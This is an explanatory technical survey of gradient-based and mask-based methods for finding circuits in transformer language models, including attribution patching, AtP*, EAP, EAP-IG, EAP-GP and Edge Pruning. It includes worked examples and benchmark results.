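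The policy also searches only the 3,000 edges that a gradient-based estimate ranks highest, because the full graph's 32,000 edges would give it too many possible actions. On nine of the ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges. But it cannot recover an edge that the estimate left out. Khadka had to exclude one well-studied behaviour, the copying of repeated text, because finding a faithful circuit for it required starting from about 16,000 candidate edges.

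## Estimating every patch at once: attribution patching

Running the model once per patch becomes impractical when the units are small. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion possible patches in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, if each neuron counts separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches. Nanda introduced it in a 2023 post subtitled "Activation Patching At Industrial Scale", which grew out of a project at Anthropic.

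### From a patch to a gradient

Take one activation and hold everything else in the clean run fixed, so that the metric M depends on that activation alone. Let a be its clean value, a′ its corrupted value, and d = a′ − a the change that a patch makes. Exact patching measures M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean value splits this into terms:

M(a′) − M(a) = d · g + ½ d · Hd + remainder

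Here g is the gradient of the metric at a, which gives the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of the activation. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

score = (a′ − a) · g

One forward pass on the clean prompt gives the activation a of every component, and one on the corrupted prompt gives a′. A single backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient g, because backpropagation computes the gradient at each activation as it moves from the output to the input. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

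Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces compute 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting the backward pass as two. Nanda admits the comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. Nanda's version puts clean activations into the corrupted run, so it uses the gradient from the corrupted run.

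Attribution patching scores are additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. The same arithmetic works for edges, as in the method of Syed and colleagues.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose the metric is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), of a single number x, which is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact patching lowers the metric from 0.982 to 0.500, a change of −0.482. Attribution patching multiplies the slope of the curve at 4, which is 0.0177, by the change in x, −4, and gives an estimate of −0.071. That is about a seventh of the true effect, because the curve is almost flat at the clean point.

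Patching in the other direction gives an overestimate. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is +1.0, while the true change is +0.482. (Averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 4 would give the exact answer, which is the idea behind integrated gradients.) Nanda considers underestimates the more serious problem. A researcher can patch the highest-scoring components exactly and discard those that don't matter, but won't check a component with a tiny score.

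On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the first MLP block and the whole residual stream. Such large patches move the model further from the point where the gradient was taken. Layer normalisation is another source of error, because it rescales a vector to a fixed size before the vector enters a component. Making the whole vector longer or shorter has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient assigns no effect to the part of a patch that points along the existing vector. One possible remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass.

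### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues studied missed components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and traced them to two causes.

One cause of missed components is saturated attention. A head applies a softmax to the products of its query and keys to get its attention weights. If only one key changes, that key's weight is a sigmoid of its product with the query, as in the example above. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero, even if the patch would move the attention elsewhere. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal.

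The remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

score = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · (gradient of the metric with respect to those weights)

For queries, this means combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys. Keys are harder, because patching each one separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' attention weights in the same proportions to one another, and a shortcut based on this reduces the time to the square of the length. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

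The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They add up the absolute values of the scores and divide by the number of layers minus one. In the example, if the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 10. In a 12-layer model, the final score would be 1.0. This exactly matches the true value only by coincidence, since the method is only meant to keep the score from becoming tiny. It takes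 one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

The evidence for this second cause is thinner. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the neurons that the method rescued. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another explanation, perhaps indirect effects that cancelled one another.

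The version with both corrections is called AtP*. It found the most important components with less compute than methods without gradients, such as patching components in blocks and then searching the blocks with large effects. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and no correction for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. For whole layers, they suggest ordinary patching. They judged each method by how well it ranked components, and did not test how close its estimates were to the true effects.

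### Bounding what the scores missed

The corrected scores can still be inaccurate, so Kramár and colleagues added a check on the components that scored too low to be selected for exact patching. They patch a random subset of these components together, record the change in the metric, and repeat this with many subsets. For each component, they subtract the average change for subsets without it from the average for subsets with it. If effects are roughly additive, this difference estimates the component's own effect.

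A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence. In one trial, on a single pair of prompts, the test revealed the largest missed component fairly early. In another, on a set of prompts where the scores had missed nothing large, the bound kept tightening with more samples. The test assumes that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate of a component's effect is off by the sum of its interactions multiplied by the chance of including each component in a subset, so smaller subsets reduce the error.

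### Adding the second-order term

The terms that attribution patching drops can also be estimated. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the error as ½ d · Hd plus a remainder whose bound grows with the cube of the size of d. Doubling d therefore multiplies the first term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons, they found that the curvature of the activation function and the curvature of the overall metric differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

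This evidence is weaker than it seems. By the chain rule, the effect of the activation function's curvature on the metric is scaled by the gradient at the neuron's output, which the formula Zhang and Wang tested leaves out. Their measurements also suggest that a neuron's nonlinearity matters. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to neurons' inputs and 4.3% for patches to their outputs, and only the activation function lies between the two.

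Their reliability score does not depend on this argument. It is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate:

R = |½ d · Hd| / |d · g|

When R is close to 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate. In the sigmoid example, R is 0.136/0.071, or about 1.9, so the score would flag the estimate as unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

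The correction adds ½ d · Hd to the estimate. The program computes the Hessian-vector product Hd without building the Hessian H, which would be enormous. It computes the gradient g, takes the product g · d, and differentiates that product to get Hd. This takes one forward and two backward passes.

In the sigmoid example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.071 to −0.207, still less than half the true value of −0.482. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the path into several steps and recompute both terms at the start of each. With two steps, the sigmoid estimate is −0.439. The table shows the average error they found for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

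| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. In Gemma-2-9B, most of the error remained even with five steps.

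Better estimates can change which heads end up in a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, part of the IOI circuit found by hand, has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching estimated that effect at less than a quarter of its true size and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. The overall ranking of the 144 heads hardly changed, so the correction mostly helped heads near the cut-off.

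Zhang and Wang also report lower errors than AtP* on Pythia-410M, 1.0% versus 2.9% for heads. They had to rebuild AtP* from its description, and their account differs from the original. They describe its second remedy as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block gradients through one layer at a time.

### What the correction costs

Whether the correction is worth computing depends on how many components share each Hessian-vector product. Computing a separate product for a single head takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that head exactly takes only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a version that needs less compute because it changes all components at once and reads off a correction for each. On GPT-2 small, it scored every edge in 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain attribution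 patching. But the shared product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others, so the corrected score no longer estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

They also propose computing R for every component and correcting only those above a threshold, which on GPT-2 small kept 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute. This seems to save little for the one-step correction, because R already contains the second-order term. The threshold makes more sense for choosing which components get the five-step version.

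*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured attribution patching's error directly, scoring all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B on the IOI task. Error here is the total absolute error as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
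| Exact patching of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Exact patching of 256 neurons, with a shared correction | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Exact patching of the highest-scoring neurons was faster and more accurate than the second-order correction. The shared correction in the fourth row relies on many neurons' errors having the same sign on a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues use 64 of the 256 exact patches on a sample of both high- and low-scoring neurons. They add the sample's median error to every estimate they have not checked, and use the other 192 patches on the highest-scoring neurons. Compared with patching only the highest-scoring neurons for the same time, this method cut the error by 17% to 26% on three tasks. It also helped in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons.

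The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The gain is mostly in estimating effect sizes, since both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Plain attribution patching followed by exact checks may be enough if the goal is only to choose neurons for a circuit.

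## Scoring edges with gradients: EAP, integrated gradients and edge selection

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the gradient estimate from single components to every edge in the graph. Most later variants keep its formula but take the gradient at different points. Others change the step that turns edge scores into a circuit.

### One score for every edge

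Take an edge from a sending component u to a receiving component v. Let z_u be the sender's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. The EAP score is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the input of the receiver v, taken in the clean run. The product estimates how much M would change if v received the corrupted output of u and everything else stayed clean.

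Edges don't need separate runs, because the receiver's input is a sum. Adding a small vector to that sum has the same effect whichever sender the vector came from, so all the edges into v share one gradient, just as all the edges out of u share one difference in u's output. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and, with separate queries, keys and values, 445 receiving inputs. One matrix multiplication gives the product of difference and gradient for every pair, and the edges are the 32,491 pairs in which the sender comes before the receiver. Scoring all of them takes three passes through the model, the same number as scoring single components.

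KL divergence does not work as the metric for EAP. It is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

The zero scores under KL divergence are an extreme case of attribution patching's tendency to underestimate effects where the metric is nearly flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed it with integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Text cannot be blended, but token vectors can. If e and e′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

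score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the formula evaluates the gradient only at the clean input and reduces to EAP. With more steps, KL divergence becomes usable, because its gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

In the sigmoid example, where patching changes x from 4 to 0, the method with five steps takes the slope at x = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slopes are 0.214, 0.140, 0.076, 0.038 and 0.018, which average 0.097. Multiplying this average by the change in x, −4, gives −0.388. This is much closer to the true change in output, −0.482, than the −0.071 estimated from the clean slope alone.

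The estimate is still too small in magnitude because each point lies at the far end of its fifth of the path, where this curve is flattest. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradients at the midpoints instead, which requires no extra computation and makes the approximation error shrink with the square of the number of steps. In the example, the midpoints 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6 give −0.482, which is correct to three decimals.

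The example makes EAP-IG look more accurate than it is in a transformer, because it has only one number to interpolate. There, a head's output does not move in a straight line when the token vectors do, and all the other components change at the same time. Adding steps therefore does not make an edge's score converge to the effect of patching that edge. With fine enough steps, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the whole difference between the clean and corrupted metric only for the edges that leave the embedding.

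Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 on three tasks and found similarly high faithfulness with every setting above two. They chose five. They suggest that few steps may suffice because a good circuit may not need accurate scores, and because a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than the photograph and black image usually compared in image recognition.

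### Blending inputs or blending activations

Blending the token vectors takes m forward and backward passes in total, because the model computes all the later activations from them. Marks and colleagues, working on sparse features, instead blended the senders' activations directly, which keeps each sender on a straight line between its two values. But an early layer and a late layer cannot be blended in the same run, because changing the early one would alter the late one's output, so this method needs m steps for each layer. With five steps, GPT-2 small takes at least 60 passes in each direction instead of five. Zhang and Wang estimate that interpolating each component separately takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

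Hanna and colleagues found that their version did about as well on the six tasks they studied as the layer-by-layer one, which takes more compute. Their version also beat a shortcut that blends all the nodes at once, from the AutoCircuit software library, on every task but IOI.

The most surprising competitor averaged only two gradients, one at the clean input and one at the corrupted input. EAP-IG with five steps was better on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. In the sigmoid example, the two-gradient average gives −0.535, which overshoots by 11%, while the five endpoints undershoot by 19%. Much of the benefit of integrated gradients seems to come from computing gradients at more than one point, and less from following the path closely.

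*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that EAP and one-step EAP-IG take gradients at different inputs in the MIB benchmark's code, so the two are not interchangeable there.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues did. The resulting circuit may not be connected. A head with no incoming edges receives only corrupted inputs, so it produces its corrupted output, just as if it were outside the circuit. A head with no outgoing edges cannot affect anything. Researchers therefore remove such nodes and their edges, repeating until no such nodes remain.

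The following invented scores show how much can disappear:

| Edge | Score | Top three | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 5 | Chosen, then removed | Kept |
| Embedding → B | 3 | Chosen, then removed | Not chosen |
| B → C | 2 | Chosen, then removed | Not chosen |
| Embedding → A | 1 | Not chosen | Kept |
| C → output | 0.5 | Not chosen | Chosen, then removed |

None of the top three edges leads into A or connects B or C to the output, so the cleanup deletes the whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with that edge's source node. Here it adds A → output first, then embedding → A, then C → output. Every node it adds can reach the output, but C has no input, so the cleanup still removes C → output.

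Greedy search produced more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges in their experiments. Mueller and colleagues needed greedy search for good performance with only one of the methods they compared, which was not a gradient method, and used the top n edges for the rest.

Edges can be ranked by signed or absolute score. Implementations usually take the gradient of a loss, defined as minus the metric, so an edge gets a positive score if corrupting it would hurt performance. Ranking by signed score therefore favours edges that help with the task, while ranking by absolute score also brings in edges that work against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score because they want the circuit to include everything that matters to the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use signed scores to find a circuit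 that performs well and absolute scores to find one that behaves like the full model.

Ranking edges by absolute score can produce small circuits that perform worse than the fully corrupted model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found this on IOI for circuits of up to 64 edges in a further-trained GPT-2 small. Faithfulness was 0.13 with 128 edges and 0.87 with 1,000. Elimadi suspects that the ranking selected harmful edges before the helpful ones that offset them, but did not test signed scores.

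### Testing the circuits on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits built from these scores reproduce the behaviour of GPT-2 small. Two of their six tasks were IOI and the year task. In the others, the model had to:

- choose the stereotyped pronoun after a profession, such as "she" after "The nurse said that"
- name a country from its capital
- choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet"
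- name the category a thing belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other", where "gems" is right (the hypernymy task)

For each task, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They ran each circuit with all edges outside it corrupted and scored its performance on a scale where 0 is the corrupted model's performance and 1 is the full model's. They aimed for a score of at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650. They also built circuits using the exact effect of patching each edge, to show how well the circuits would perform with no estimation error.

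EAP failed most clearly on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It selected many heads with no incoming edges, and at 100 and 200 edges the cleanup left an empty circuit. Unlike all the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, which is essential on this task.

On hypernymy, the gap between EAP and the others was large and grew with circuit size. At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's was about half as faithful. Even the circuits based on exact patching were less faithful than EAP-IG's. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG's higher score may not mean its circuit is better, because a circuit can score well by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance. EAP-IG was also ahead by at least 0.2 at every size on naming countries,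 and by about 0.1 for small circuits on the year task.

On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. This shortfall did not appear when the two methods scored edges with KL divergence. On the pronoun task, both trailed exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges but still reached more than 0.8.

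EAP-IG's advantage came from better identifying the few dozen most important edges, not from consistently more accurate estimates of exact patching. On some tasks a single missing edge can ruin a circuit, so a circuit can contain most of the expected nodes and still not work. The smallest EAP circuit that included 90% of the nodes in the IOI circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0, and the equivalent circuit for the year task had a faithfulness of 0.51.

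In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again outperformed EAP wherever the two methods differed clearly. The complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur, although Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits in these models. Measuring faithfulness was the slowest step, taking longer than computing the scores.

### Letting the model choose the path

The straight path that EAP-IG follows can pass through regions where the gradient is close to zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found such regions in the first and last fifths of the path for one edge on the IOI task. With only five steps, some of the gradients that EAP-IG averages contribute almost nothing.

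Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model's own gradients determine the path. It starts at the clean activation x and moves towards a point where the model's output G would match its output on the corrupted activation x′. At each step, it computes

g = gradient of ‖G(x_j) − G(x′)‖² with respect to x_j

x_(j+1) = x_j − g/‖g‖

The score multiplies the usual difference between the sender's two outputs by the average gradient at the points along the path. The reasoning is that a step that changes the output quickly is unlikely to lead into a flat region.

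EAP-GP's formula has a weaker theoretical basis than integrated gradients. On a curved path, integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, whereas EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Its steps also have a fixed length of 1, so five steps may not end at the corrupted activation.

The table shows how faithful the circuits were, in percent, when Zhang and colleagues kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges (about 810).

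| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 57 | 62 | 80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 |
| Stereotyped pronouns | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Country from capital | 61 | 92 | 94 |
| Hypernymy | 46 | 56 | 67 |
| Later year | 96 | 99 | 99 |

EAP-GP was well ahead on three tasks and about level with EAP-IG on the other three. EAP-GP's 18-point lead on IOI depends on circuit size, since EAP-IG was slightly ahead, 43% to 41%, at 1% of the edges. In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's lead was never more than about 3 points on IOI but reached 14 on hypernymy. EAP-GP was also much slower, taking 233 seconds on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

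Elimadi found no public implementation of EAP-GP and independently wrote one from the description, using a single path shared by all edges to save compute. This version did worse than EAP-IG on both IOI and the year task, and on IOI its average faithfulness across circuit sizes was negative. Choosing the edges with a greedy search that keeps the circuit connected improved both methods, but EAP-IG still did better. Elimadi could not rule out a bug, so the result is better evidence of how hard EAP-GP is to reproduce than of its quality. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, includes EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP among its stable algorithms.

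### Filtering and choosing edges more carefully

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. It used two scores, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first is faithfulness, where higher is better and values above 1 mean that the circuit's logit difference exceeds the full model's. The second is the distance between faithfulness and 1, where lower is better.

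Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how the circuit is built from them. They first noticed that the scores depend on the prompts. When they computed them on ten samples of the IOI data for GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges were positive in some samples and negative in others. (They left out edges with an average score close to zero.)

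Their filter scores each edge on ten bootstrap datasets, each made by sampling from the original dataset with replacement. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores and forms the interval μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10. An edge stays only if the whole interval lies on one side of a fixed threshold. With a threshold of zero, for example, an edge with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would stay, because its interval runs from 0.009 to 0.071.

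This filter is more lenient than one using a true 95% interval. The spread across bootstrap datasets already measures the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. Without the division, the interval in the example would run from −0.058 to 0.138, and the filter would remove the edge.

Their second change is to reserve part of the circuit for helpful edges. For a circuit of 1,000 edges and a reserved share of 0.6, the method first takes the 600 edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the other 400 places with the remaining edges that have the highest absolute scores. The best share differs between models and tasks, so the researcher has to tune it each time.

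The third change replaces the greedy search with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Each edge e has a score a(e) and a variable x_e, which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. The program maximises the sum of a(e) · x_e under these constraints:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It includes the input and the output.
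- An edge can be in the circuit only if the nodes at both ends are.
- Every node except the input has an incoming edge, and every node except the output has an outgoing one.

A further constraint can set the minimum share of positive edges. Greedy search might miss a strong pair of edges because the first edge it would have to add is weak, whereas the program optimizes over all combinations at once.

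Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were only modestly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are now the main limitation. Adding up the scores also assumes that the edges' effects are independent, but self-repair and redundant heads violate this assumption. Integer programming becomes slow on larger graphs, so they tested only three of the benchmark's four models.

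Bootstrapping was the most useful change for average faithfulness, which it improved on all six combinations of model and task in the validation data. But it could badly hurt the other score, average distance, which it raised from 0.025 to 0.285 on IOI with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used integer programming with bootstrapping for average faithfulness, and integer programming with the fixed share for average distance. On the public test data, each of these two methods beat greedy search in four of the six cases.

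### Averaging several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a second paper whose title begins *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined edge scores from EAP and two forms of EAP-IG, one that interpolates inputs and one that interpolates activations. All three methods estimate the effect of patching an edge, so their scores are on the same scale. The team tried the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum and the minimum of each edge's scores, and the plain mean worked best. The maximum behaves roughly like a union of the circuits, and the minimum like an intersection.

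However, it did not beat the best single method overall. The table gives average faithfulness on the competition's private test data, where higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Mean of the three methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Mean of the three and edge pruning | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

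The last row adds scores from edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. The team started it from the EAP-IG scores. This combination only tied with EAP-IG on the average distance from 1, at 0.03.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains in the competition as notable, but its comparison makes the entries look somewhat better than they were. The baseline figures in its table match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test data, while the entries' figures come from the private data. Compared with the private baseline in the first row above, the entry by Nikankin and colleagues matched it for GPT-2 small on IOI (1.89) and did slightly worse on the two Qwen tasks (1.71 and 1.04).

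## Learning which components to keep: masks trained by gradient descent

Gradient-based scores rate each edge separately, and the circuit is then built by adding up the scores as if the edges worked independently. Training a mask avoids this assumption. The mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edge to keep. With the model's own weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together so that the masked model behaves like the full one while keeping as few edges as possible. Because other edges are already partly removed at each update, an edge's number reflects what it adds to the edges that remain.

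### Blending clean and corrupted values

Edge Pruning, the best-known method of this kind, comes from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Each component i receives a blend from every earlier component j:

input to i = Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · y′_j ]

Here y_j is the output of j in the masked run, y′_j is its output on the corrupted prompt, and z_ji is the mask on the edge from j to i. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 ablates it as ACDC would. At 0.5, i receives the average of the two outputs.

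The blend is used only during training, because gradient descent needs a gradient and a yes-or-no choice doesn't provide a useful one. But a trained mask could end up with a value of 0.4 for thousands of edges, which doesn't correspond to any circuit, and rounding those values to 0 or 1 could change the model's behaviour.

Each component also needs its own blend of earlier outputs, so they can't all share a single running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues store every earlier output and compute a separate sum for each component, which takes more memory than an ordinary run.

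### The hard concrete distribution and its penalty

To push masks towards 0 and 1, most methods add noise. They use the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018 for pruning networks. Each edge has one learned number, log α. At every training step, the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ( (2/3) · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α )

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.1))

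where σ is the sigmoid. The second line stretches s, which lies between 0 and 1, to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off both ends. Everything that falls below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1. With log α = −3, for example, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a mask of 0, while u = 0.9 gives about 0.11.

The size of a circuit is the number of masks that are not zero, known as the L0 norm. This count has no useful gradient, but its expected value does. A mask is above zero whenever s exceeds 1/12, and for these settings the probability of that works out as

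P(z > 0) = σ( 1.5 · (log α + 2.40) )

The L0 penalty is the sum of these probabilities over all edges. The mask is exactly 0 in about 92% of draws at log α = −4, and exactly 1 in about 92% at log α = 4. When log α is near 0, most draws fall between 0 and 1, so the noise exposes undecided edges to many different blends.

Bhaskar and colleagues choose a target sparsity t, the share of edges to remove, instead of a fixed penalty per edge. They add λ₁(t − q) + λ₂(t − q)² to the loss, where q is the current sparsity. Training lowers the rest of the loss while raising λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as the circuit is too large. The target starts at 0 and rises steadily. It can exceed 1, a sparsity no circuit can reach, so that the penalty keeps pushing the circuit to shrink. When training ends, every mask above a threshold such as 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

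### From masks on weights to masks on edges

In 2021, Cao and colleagues used hard concrete masks for subnetwork probing, with one mask for each weight of the model. A subset of weights does not show which component feeds which, so Conmy and colleagues moved the masks to the nodes of the computational graph when they compared the method with ACDC, which performed better.

Bhaskar and colleagues put the masks on edges, which allows finer selection but requires learning far more mask values. With edge masks alone, training had trouble reaching high sparsity. They therefore gave each node a mask too and multiplied it by the masks on the node's outgoing edges, so that a single node mask can remove all of those edges together.

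"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares the method with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts to find and to test the circuits. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. With 200 prompts and circuits of about 1,100 edges (3.4%), the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. This measure somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which is trained directly on KL divergence.

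On the easier tasks, IOI with a single template and gendered pronouns, Edge Pruning was about level with the other methods for large circuits and slightly better for small ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that in simple tasks a local test of each edge is already a good guide. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of the two compiled transformers, as ACDC had.

The most ambitious test used CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", given either an instruction or three solved examples.

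| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with the examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. Matching the model's accuracy is easier than matching its behaviour, though. On those same prompts, which have two possible answers, the two circuits gave the same answer as the model only 90% and 91% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues also considered more than a thousand edges too many to interpret fully.

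### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson also put hard concrete masks on edges, then replaced the distribution with a simpler one. In uniform gradient sampling, each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. For each prompt, the method draws a mask value for the edge:

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
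- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

An edge with θ = 0.5 gets a blended value on 25% of prompts. At θ = 0.95, it gets one on under 5% of prompts and is kept in full on about 93%. Blending is therefore most frequent for edges whose inclusion is most uncertain.

The method updates θ using the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask value, averaged over the prompts where that value was blended, plus the gradient of a sparsity penalty. Because the blends are uniform, the averaged gradient estimates the exact effect of restoring the edge. This is the same approach as integrated gradients, except that the other edges are a random draw from the current circuit.

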